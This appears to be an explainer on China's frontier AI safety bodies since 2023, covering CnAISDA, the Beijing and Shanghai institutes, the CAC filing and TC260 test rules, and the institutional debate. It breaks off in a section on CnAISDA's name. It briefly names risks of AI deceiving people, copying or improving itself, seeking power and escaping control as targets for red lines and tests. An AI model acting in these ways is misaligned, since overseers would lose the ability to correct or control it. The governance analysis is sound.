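# Frontier AI safety institutions in China since 2023, and the debate over who should do what

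## What an AI safety institution does, and who governs AI in China

Since 2023 a number of governments have set up public bodies to study the most capable AI systems and test them for serious risks. China had no such body in 2023, but by late 2026 it had a national network of research institutions, several city-backed institutes, state testing programmes and a standards group for AI safety. Chinese officials and experts largely no longer debate whether the country needs bodies for research and testing, only how to share out the work. Observers often conclude that the need for AI safety institutions in general is settled, but China has no agency with both the skill to test the most capable models and the legal power to act on the results, and it has not decided whether it wants one.

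### Two terms: frontier AI and anquan

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that run on them (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence). A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now. The discussion is mostly about two kinds of danger. People might misuse a model, for example to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or a system might act outside human direction in a way that nobody can reliably stop or correct. Specialists call the second danger loss of control.

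Chinese uses one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the same two characters appear in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. The official Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the national network that China presented in February 2025, contains the ambiguous phrase 发展与安全. A reader thinking of AI safety summits will take this as "development and safety", but a Chinese official may well read it as "development and security", a pairing that Xi Jinping uses often and that covers far more than AI.

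A ministry that promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may therefore have censorship, data leaks, hacking or runaway systems in mind, and readers can tell which only from the risks listed in the rest of the document. The usage also predates the current international debate. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had formed, according to DigiChina.

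### What AI safety institutes do

Chinese institutions are usually compared with foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs), government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI for serious risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined the earliest ones, in the UK, the US and Japan. All were technical government bodies with a clear remit for the safety of advanced systems rather than for AI in general, and none had regulatory powers.

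Araujo and colleagues sort the work into three functions. The first is technical research, above all evaluation, which means running a model through tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The second is standards, which range from the light-touch procedures drawn up by the Japanese and US institutes to EU work that feeds into regulation. The third is cooperation, with foreign governments and between the state and industry at home. Critics cited by IAPS, the think tank behind the study, worry that the institutes specialise too narrowly, are too close to the companies whose products they test, and duplicate existing bodies such as standards committees. The map of Chinese bodies below shows why this last criticism is stronger in China than in most places.

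A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm or act against the people controlling it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent American example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. The questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and are meant to measure how much a model would help a novice and whether its safeguards respond sensibly. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The results of such a test do not by themselves oblige anyone to act.

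Britain's AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November 2023 as the permanent successor to the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute is not a regulator, that its results serve as early warnings, and that developers still decide whether to release their models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a sharper focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and expressly excludes bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. The minister responsible nevertheless insisted that this work would not change. A Chinese translation could use the same name before and after, because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and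 "security". The institute now lists itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

The UK institute still relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, it was testing the newest systems before release in autumn 2026. This was shortly after reports that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

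The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but does not change the legal definition.

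NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks: making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, helping with voluntary standards, and evaluating rival countries' systems. The centre has already assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. People measure China against this US centre, but it is neither powerful nor especially stable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research.

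### Three meanings of "a dedicated institution"

Much confusion about China comes from using one phrase for three different things.

A dedicated institution can be a network, like CnAISDA, that coordinates existing organisations and gives foreigners a point of contact. It can also be an institute that tests models with its own staff and tools, as the British one does. Or it can be an agency with the power to require developers to submit models for testing and to stop or delay a release. Such agencies are rare, and the nearest foreign example is the EU AI Office. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* contrasts the Office with the national institutes because the Office enforces a binding law, the EU AI Act, which includes rules for advanced AI.

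What a government must provide varies greatly between these forms. A network can start with a website and a list of members, and it takes nothing away from any ministry. A testing institute needs money, computing power, scarce specialists and access to the models. An agency with binding powers needs a legal basis, and it must take authority from ministries that already hold some or persuade them to share it. A government can therefore be enthusiastic about a network, content with several competing testers, and undecided or hostile about an agency. The Chinese debate may have moved from whether to have an institution to who should run it for some of these forms but not others, and an expert who welcomes "China's AISI" has not expressed a view on who should be able to block a model.

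### Who governs AI in China

Before China had anything it called an AISI, several organisations with different owners were already doing much of the work of one. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* used public sources to identify candidates for every function. For evaluation, it recommended CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory that both builds and tests models. For standards, it recommended TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. For international cooperation, it pointed to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another government-backed laboratory.

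Authority over AI in China is also spread across different bodies. The fullest recent account is Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written with new US-China AI talks in mind. The table is based on that briefing, with details from IAPS on which organizations the technical bodies belong to.

| State body | What it controls | Technical bodies it can draw on |
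|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, algorithms, data rules, clearance of generative AI services | CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team; TC260, which formally belongs to the national standards body |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and many technical standards | CAICT; CCID, a second think tank |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure | None named for model testing |
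| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and innovation strategy | None named for model testing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | International talks on AI | None of its own; it leans on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Policing of network security and cybercrime, protection of critical infrastructure | Linked research institutes, not named |
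| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and state-security risks | Linked research institutes, not named |

Of these, CAC has the most direct control over AI products. To offer a generative AI service to the public, a company must go through CAC's filing and registration system, and developers of the underlying large models must complete security assessments. China can therefore keep an AI service off its market. But CAC developed around information control. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Experience in judging whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable does not prepare regulators to judge whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

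MIIT approaches AI from an industrial perspective and wants Chinese firms to grow. It has the stronger technical staff through CAICT, which runs evaluations and, as IAPS notes, has a leading role in the national AI industry alliance. CAICT's closeness to companies gives it influence over their practices, but critics of the Western institutes complain about this sort of relationship.

The other ministries have narrower roles. NDRC has gained influence in AI policy but concentrates on data centres and the supply chain. MOST funds research, and its vice ministers have represented China at AI safety summits. MFA can negotiate principles abroad but lacks both the rank and the technical capacity to direct the ministries that would have to implement them. MPS supervises companies' network security through a system of graded protection levels, which overlaps with CAC's responsibilities. The armed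 forces are outside this structure and have their own channels for following civilian AI.

Some of the most capable technical organisations do not fit into the table because they do not answer to any one of these ministries as CAICT answers to MIIT. They include the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), whose head, Zeng Yi, is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These organisations can publish test results and risk frameworks, but they cannot give companies orders.

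Party commissions and senior leaders oversee the ministries, and responsibility for AI is divided at this level too. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, sits on the party commission that oversees CAC. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, handles economic planning and science, while another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, handles industry through MIIT. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of placing AI under a single chain of command. It also concludes that Beijing still lacks an empowered evaluator for frontier AI, meaning a body that combines testing skill with authority. If the fragmentation is deliberate, reorganising technical staff would not be enough to create such a body, because somebody powerful would have to give up some authority.

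### What counts as evidence of a debate

Chinese ministries seldom argue with each other in public, so anyone following the policy debate has to rely on indirect evidence, and each kind has its own weaknesses.

National plans carry the most authority but usually the least detail. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that the country would take an active part in the global governance of AI. This was a reliable sign of ambition, but the plan did not indicate which body would take part. China did not present a counterpart to the foreign institutes until 2025.

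Official frameworks and standards are more specific. TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers weapons misuse and loss of control, and Asia Society regards it as the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. Because the framework is voluntary, it is good evidence of which risks officials recognise but not of what companies must do. IAPS found that an early draft of a TC260 document on testing generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including AI deception and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard that grew out of it did not. It is unclear from the documents whether anyone objected to covering such risks at all or merely thought they did not belong in a standard about chatbot outputs.

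Legal scholars also write draft laws. These can be very informative about institutions because, unlike most official plans, a draft law has to specify which agency holds which power. But a scholars' draft has no legal force, and it shows only that respected people consider an idea worth proposing and safe to propose, not that a ministry supports it.

Speeches by scientists are the most plentiful source and the hardest to weigh. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, says that experts avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable room to speak their minds where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. The essay doubts that the talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners, since most of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. CnAISDA's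 first website, by contrast, was only in English, which suggests that it was meant for foreign readers.

Statements about AI safety by Chinese research leaders are easier to judge alongside their institutions' resources and their own interests. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and has called for spending on risks to match the enthusiasm for development, but his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, makes similar appeals for balance, and his laboratory has one of the larger safety research groups in the country. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned about unreliable AI for years and is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Zhou's statements are therefore a better guide than Huang's to what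 an institution will do, though none of this shows that any of the three is insincere.

The whole record is also biased, because professors, think tanks and diplomats publish and give talks, while the security ministries mostly do not. If the MSS or MPS wants a say over frontier models, that could easily be missing from public sources, so the ministries' silence is weak evidence that they are content to leave the matter to others.

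## Whether China needed a safety institute, 2023 to 2024

### The 2023 measures and their tests

China completed its first rules for generative AI several months before Britain and the US announced their institutes. On 10 July 2023, CAC and six other regulators, including NDRC, MOST and the Ministry of Education, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). CAC had published a draft in April. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) write in *The State of AI Safety in China* that officials relaxed this restrictive draft after hearing from industry, and that the change signalled that the government wanted companies to keep building more capable models. All three work for Concordia AI, a non-governmental group in Beijing that researches AI safety and advises on policy.

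The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and development, or systems that a company uses without offering them to the public. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

The Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the procedures. The algorithm filing, which predates the Measures, requires a self-assessment report among other documents. For the large model filing, the provider applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the application to CAC, and CAC publishes a number for each model that passes. A company that only connects its product to a listed model can use a simpler registration process. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, the authorities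 had registered at least 117 generative AI products by March 2024, starting the previous August with chatbots and models from Baidu, Zhipu AI and ByteDance.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the content of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which names 31 risks. The developer must sample its training data, and if it checks the sample by hand, it must check at least 4,000 items and find at least 96% free of the listed risks. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. From a second bank, of questions the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third bank contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and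 ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, which prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

Eight of the 31 risks are breaches of "socialist core values", which range from subversion to pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individual rights such as privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 concerns whether a model can find flaws in software or help somebody make a pathogen. The general provisions tell providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but they set no test questions or pass mark for these risks.

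More questions of the same kind would not have filled the gap. A pass mark of 90% allows one bad answer in ten, which a regulator may accept for offensive text but could hardly accept for weapons, where a single set of working instructions is enough to do harm. The tests also record how a model answers when asked, while a dangerous-capability evaluation has to measure what the model could do, including for a user who has got round its refusals. TC260 also lets providers either hire an outside firm or assess themselves, in which case the responsible managers must sign the report. The companies Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the tests, alongside CNCERT, the Shanghai AI Lab and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

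The document is not binding, and its effect depends on how regulators, developers and assessment firms use it, as Jia (贾) notes in a policy brief on algorithm assessments, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. He still considers it an essential first step, because no national body had previously specified what an algorithm safety assessment should examine. In practice, a provider that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it, since it is written for the filing procedure and gives regulators criteria to apply. The State Administration for Market Regulation followed in April 2025 with a full national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which came into force that November.

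Some specialists thought the filing regime could support more ambitious oversight. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng suggested that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to add a test for that risk to the self-assessments they already had to submit. Jeff Ding of George Washington University made a similar point about the algorithm registry in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). They are right about the law, since CAC would need little new authority to ask for such a test. But it would need people who could judge the results, and in 2023 no Chinese institution was responsible for providing them.

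### Early calls for more

China made its first formal commitment on frontier AI in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit's opening. He stressed human control over AI and a greater say for developing countries, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse. The declaration supports continued research on frontier AI safety and "an inclusive global dialogue", but it did not commit China to setting up any institution.

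*Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, reports that Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the joint statement, in which governments declared a shared ambition to develop an international network for AI safety science. Signing would have gone further than agreeing at Bletchley that the risks were real, because the Seoul statement pointed towards cooperation with foreign safety institutes.

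Scientists made more specific proposals than diplomats did. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers, mostly Chinese and Western. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI. It should not copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. They also wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. Signatories of the meetings' statements included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI.

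Four of these five subjects, all but power-seeking, overlap with TC260's brief appeal of the previous month, so the scientists and the standards drafters had much the same worries. But China's existing filing requirement depended on whether a service reached the public, while the scientists' registration proposal would have depended on what a model could do, which someone would have had to measure first.

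The same circle proposed reserving a share of research money for safety. Yao and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, signed an international call in late 2023 to spend a third of AI research and development funds on safety. Sixth Tone reported lower figures from people closer to business. Lee Kai-Fu, who had just founded an AI company, suggested assigning at least a fifth of researchers to safety, and Zhang Ya-Qin suggested devoting 10% of capital to it. Ant Group, the payments company, claimed that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models already worked on ethics, but outsiders cannot check this.

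State spending was far below any of these shares. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research, gave 3 million yuan, or about $400,000, in its first grants for value alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values). Only two of the programme's six research topics were about safety. Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding. An institute with its own budget would have been one remedy, but the proposals for a spending quota did not require one, because companies and universities could have spent the money themselves.

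In the autumn of 2023 two industry associations set up committees for AI *anquan*. The Cyber Security Association of China, which CAC oversees, created an expert committee on AI safety and security governance on 12 October. According to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other companies initiated the committee, and 58 organisations joined. Lu Wei, deputy director of CNCERT, became chairman. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Lab became vice chairmen.

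On paper this brought together the regulator's technical arm, the two best-known government-backed laboratories and much of the industry. Its declared mission was innovation, industrial cooperation and self-discipline, and its topics included content, data, privacy and intellectual property. By the following spring it had released a collection of Chinese training data and done some testing, which it did not describe. Zhou, Ng and Tse expected it to concentrate on content and cybersecurity. A rival, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, had announced its own safety committee a month before this one. It showed more interest in frontier risks and held a seminar on risks from artificial general intelligence in January 2024. So within a few months of the Measures, the CAC and MIIT camps each had an industry committee for AI *anquan*, but neither could require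 anything of developers.

Gao Wen, who had lectured Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, also warned officials in two articles in Party newspapers in late 2023. He wrote that artificial general intelligence might lead to human extinction and called for safety, control and alignment. This was a new way to reach officials, because experts had mostly discussed such risks at AI conferences.

### The Third Plenum

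The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that has traditionally set the direction of economic reform, from 15 to 18 July 2024. It adopted a resolution on the last day and published it on 21 July, according to CGTN's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* reports that the resolution contains about 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029.

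The Third Plenum's 2024 resolution mentions AI regulation twice. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) lists a promise to improve the system for developing and managing generative AI, directly after one on reforming internet management, and a separate promise to set up an "AI security supervision system". The first continues the work of the 2023 Measures, while the second was new. Ng translates the second as a promise of oversight systems to ensure the *safety* of AI, because the original word, *anquan*, can mean either "security" or "safety".

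The context helps clarify what the promise means. It appears in the section on national security, which the Jamestown Foundation noted had no equivalent in the corresponding 2013 resolution. Within that section, it is in a passage on threats to public safety that also covers natural disasters. The official study materials, which Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee edited, also group AI with cybersecurity and biological security. They urge officials to prevent risks in advance and minimise them, and they refer favourably to the EU's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards.

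Outside readers drew strong conclusions from the passage. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) inferred that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. Ng called the passage one of the strongest public signals that the top leadership was concerned. Elmgren and Guest considered it the most telling sign that some officials worried about catastrophic risks.

The placement partly supports them. Officials who only wanted tighter control of chatbot answers could rely on the other promise, which appears beside internet management. But the group also includes cybersecurity, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has written that the Party's older phrase about making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" had mainly concerned national security and Chinese control of the technology. Leaders who put AI next to biological security may have been thinking of runaway systems,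 hostile foreign ones, or both.

The Central Committee did not name a ministry to run the new system or mention an institute. The system would not necessarily need a new institution, since it could consist of rules that existing regulators enforce, and with a 2029 deadline, nobody had to decide quickly. That autumn, researchers at IAPS found no sign that anyone had set up the system.

### The arguments on each side

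By the summer of 2024, people in and outside China were openly discussing a Chinese safety institute, and there were rumours that the government would found one. Chinese commentators argued for some of the main positions in public, while foreign analysts inferred the reasons behind others from the government's behaviour.

| Position | Who held it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China should found an institute and join the foreign ones | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, July 2024 | Public statements, reported by Elmgren and Guest |
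| Severe AI risks call for a proper testing regime | CAICT, mid-2024 | Chinese report, cited by Elmgren and Guest |
| A single official contact would make cooperation easier | Elmgren and Guest | Outsiders' own argument |
| Development is the best route to security | Yin Hejun, minister of science and technology | Chinese essay, summarised by Zhou, Ng and Tse |
| Existing rules and local trials should come before a new law | A senior official of the National People's Congress | Chinese speech, summarised by Ng |
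| A Western model would look bad, and China might not be let in | Attributed to Chinese leaders by Elmgren and Guest | Outsiders' inference |

Yao and Zhang argued most directly for a Chinese institute, which they wanted so that China could join the growing international network of such institutes. Scientists had been able to agree in Yao and Zhang's own dialogues, but they could not commit a government. Elmgren and Guest added that, without an official body, foreigners had to guess which Chinese organisation had influence, and that a central institute would presumably have an established way to involve senior leaders.

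An institute was not a condition of joining the network, which weakened the argument that China needed one to become a member. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes. They did not invite China, although the US commerce secretary had hinted that individual Chinese scientists might attend. Relations with Washington mattered more than having an institute, and some American officials had reportedly opposed even China's presence at Bletchley.

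The argument that there were gaps in testing had better support. CAICT's report described AI as a "sword of Damocles" and cited the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about an AI takeover to explain why evaluation was necessary. In its own document, TC260 asked developers to watch for such dangers but gave them no way to do so, which supports the argument. But CAICT hoped to do the evaluation itself. It had tested AI products since 2018 and published its first safety benchmark that April. Its report made a good argument for more testing, and possibly also an argument against a new institute that would compete with CAICT.

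Nobody seems to have made an equally direct public case against an institute. Yin's essay, in a magazine overseen by CAC, described AI as the new focus of competition between great powers and said that "development is the greatest security". But he also asked for "equal emphasis on development and governance" and supported more international cooperation. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023 and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as *全球人工智能治理倡议*, likewise gives development and *anquan* equal weight. Such language does not rule out an institute, but it suggests that any new body would have to present itself as helping the industry. The 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, suggests the same. It launched a programme to spread AI through the economy and did not mention large models or general intelligence.

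The claim that existing institutions were enough had a factual basis. CAC could already keep a service off the market, and the standards committee could revise its tests faster than the legislature could pass a law. The National People's Congress official preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and let local governments experiment. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper on China's approach to AI governance by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group, takes a similar view. It argues that China had already formed a basic consensus and a framework for governing generative AI, which it would keep improving as the technology changed. The paper also describes the US as the leader in both technology and industrial use.

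Alibaba had an obvious interest in avoiding another regulator. The position of its co-author, the Tsinghua institute, is harder to explain, because Xue Lan, who runs it, had also called for a third of research funds to go to safety. He could consistently think the rules for chatbots adequate and still want far more research on what comes after chatbots. The regulatory framework could not supply the research and testing, so the argument that existing institutions were enough works much better against a new regulator than against a technical institute.

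Legal scholars took a different view of the regulators. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and another under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law wrote a second model law. Zhou, Ng and Tse list a new government agency for AI and special oversight of large foundation models among the two drafts' main provisions. CAC, MOST and the Foreign Ministry attended a discussion of Zhang's draft with legislative staff, though their attendance does not mean they backed the proposal.

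The argument that China distrusted a foreign model is the least certain. Elmgren and Guest reasoned that a country with ambitions to lead in AI governance would "presumably" not enjoy copying Britain and the US, and that a refusal after founding an institute would be embarrassing. China's decision not to sign in Seoul and its stated preference for the United Nations as the main forum fit this reading. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called in March 2024 for an AI governance body under the UN. But the Party's own study materials described the safety summits and American standards favourably, and it is not known whether anyone senior objected to the idea of an AI safety institute because of where it came from.

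### Beijing and Shanghai compete for the role

Two cities acted while the national government did not. Shanghai unveiled its AI Safety Governance Laboratory in July 2024, at the close of the World AI Conference. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest's full survey for IAPS, the laboratory's founders were the governance research centre of the Shanghai AI Lab and a municipal centre that measures and certifies information security. The city's economic bureau and cyberspace office supported the project. The laboratory planned to research safety standards, build technical tools for governance and help the AI industry grow.

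Several organisations jointly founded Beijing's counterpart, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi. It was reportedly working on a system for assessing AI ethics and safety, and on a "Safe AI Foundation Model". Its Chinese name uses the word for "laboratory", as Shanghai's does, but its English name uses "institute" and is shortened to Beijing-AISI, an abbreviation foreign visitors would immediately recognise.

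The institute was founded in 2024, though some accounts give February 2025. The IAPS survey, published in October 2024, dates it to September, citing the institute's own website. The institute also hosted a meeting with Britain's AI Safety Institute that October. The founding month is less certain, since Elmgren and Guest wrote elsewhere that Zeng was in charge "as of mid-2024". China presented CnAISDA in February 2025, and confusion between the two bodies may explain the later date.

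Another of Zeng's candidates was the Chinese AI Safety Network, which he announced on X in June 2024 and called "complementary" to the foreign institutes. Its website was only in English and linked to work that member organisations had already published. The IAPS researchers doubted that the network was a real centre of activity.

Elmgren and Guest concluded that the two cities were "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level". This is an inference, since neither institute announced such an ambition. There is reasonable evidence for it in Beijing's case, where the institute's English name and the British visit both make sense as a bid for international recognition. Shanghai's intentions are less clear, and its actions look more like ordinary municipal support for a growing industry. Shanghai's institute had the advantage of being backed by a laboratory with staff, computing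 power and its own published safety tests, while Zeng brought Beijing's institute a long record of speaking at international forums, including the UN and the Bletchley summit.

Competition of this kind is a normal part of Chinese policymaking. Ng explains that the central government often lets cities and provinces try out a policy before adopting it nationally. By 2024, at least six provincial-level governments had issued policies on large models or general AI, and Beijing's included a call for tests and benchmarks of AI safety. A city that built a working institute early could hope that it would become the national model and bring in staff and money.

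In 2024, Beijing and Shanghai were competing over who should run a safety institution while China was still deciding whether it needed one. Elmgren and Guest suspected that this competition might have delayed the decision. They suggested that similar manoeuvring might be going on inside the party-state over a national institute's location, staff and goals, and that the variety of foreign models might have made agreement harder, because there was no standard design to follow.

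### The counterparts IAPS found

The IAPS survey looked for Chinese organisations that already did the work of the British and American institutes. It reviewed English-language reporting on Chinese AI governance, then searched in Chinese for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute" and for terms linked to testing, standards and international cooperation, and repeated the searches on Chinese government websites. To qualify, an organisation had to perform at least one of these functions and have close ties to the state. The method was thorough for organisations that publish, but it would have missed any testing that the security ministries kept to themselves.

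IAPS recommended five organisations to foreign governments, all described above. It advised against partnering with Peng Cheng Lab, Gao Wen's institution, because of the lab's close links to the military, although the lab supplies computing power for training large models and some of its researchers work on safety. IAPS also left out two standards groups because they had so far done too little on advanced AI.

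The most important exclusion was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its central role in censorship made it an undesirable partner for democratic governments, and as a regulator it was structured differently from their safety institutes. Yet the authors judged that if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help make biological weapons, CAC would probably be the one to do it. The organisations that foreigners could usefully talk to about dangerous capabilities therefore had no power to stop a release.

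Even the recommended organisations often tested for different things than the UK's AI Safety Institute did. The safety and values section of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's FlagEval platform checked whether a model slandered the Communist Party, harmed the national image or departed from socialist ideology. It also checked whether a model helped with cyberattacks and other crimes or leaked private information. The Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that includes biological, chemical and cyber weapons, was closer to the foreign institutes' work. By late 2024, China had the parts of a safety institute, but only some of them had been built for frontier risks.

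Elmgren and Guest expected a future Chinese institute to draw on these organisations, either by taking their people and ideas or by "stitching together a consortium". China chose a consortium, CnAISDA, and IAPS noted in August 2025 that most of the institutions that joined it were already in the survey.

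## A national network instead of an agency, 2025

### The launch in Paris

China presented CnAISDA, its counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. CnAISDA hosted the event, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory led by Andrew Yao. More than 150 people registered and over 140,000 watched online, according to the Tsinghua institute's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, who chaired the meeting, called CnAISDA China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in dialogue and joint work with its foreign counterparts.

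Much of the day was about the benefits of AI. Hu Guodong, who directs an MIIT laboratory for evaluating AI systems, spoke about uses in farming, business and medicine. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a foreign guest, made the plainest call for testing. He wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as new drugs do. In the organisers' account, none of the Chinese speakers proposed that CnAISDA carry out such evaluations.

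CnAISDA also handed out a founding document with six proposals. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on dozens of interviews, reprints it in English and Chinese. Under the proposals, the United Nations would be the main forum for consultation, and the world's safety institutes would share practices alongside it. Countries would keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and organised crime, use science to agree on red lines, invest in safety research and help poorer countries build their own expertise.

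One proposal concerns AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version includes "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning. The difference matters because a threshold would commit somebody to measuring models against it. The members do not promise in either version to test anything through CnAISDA.

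Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese institute to a small group of scientists and former officials with contacts abroad. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Tegmark raised the idea. Months of rumour and rivalry between candidates followed. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly comparable to a safety institute. That is an exact translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so somebody had chosen the name, and probably the organisation's form, about five months before the launch.

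### "Network" in Chinese, "association" in English

Unlike the English name, the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety, includes the word "research", and ends in *wangluo* ("network") instead of "association".

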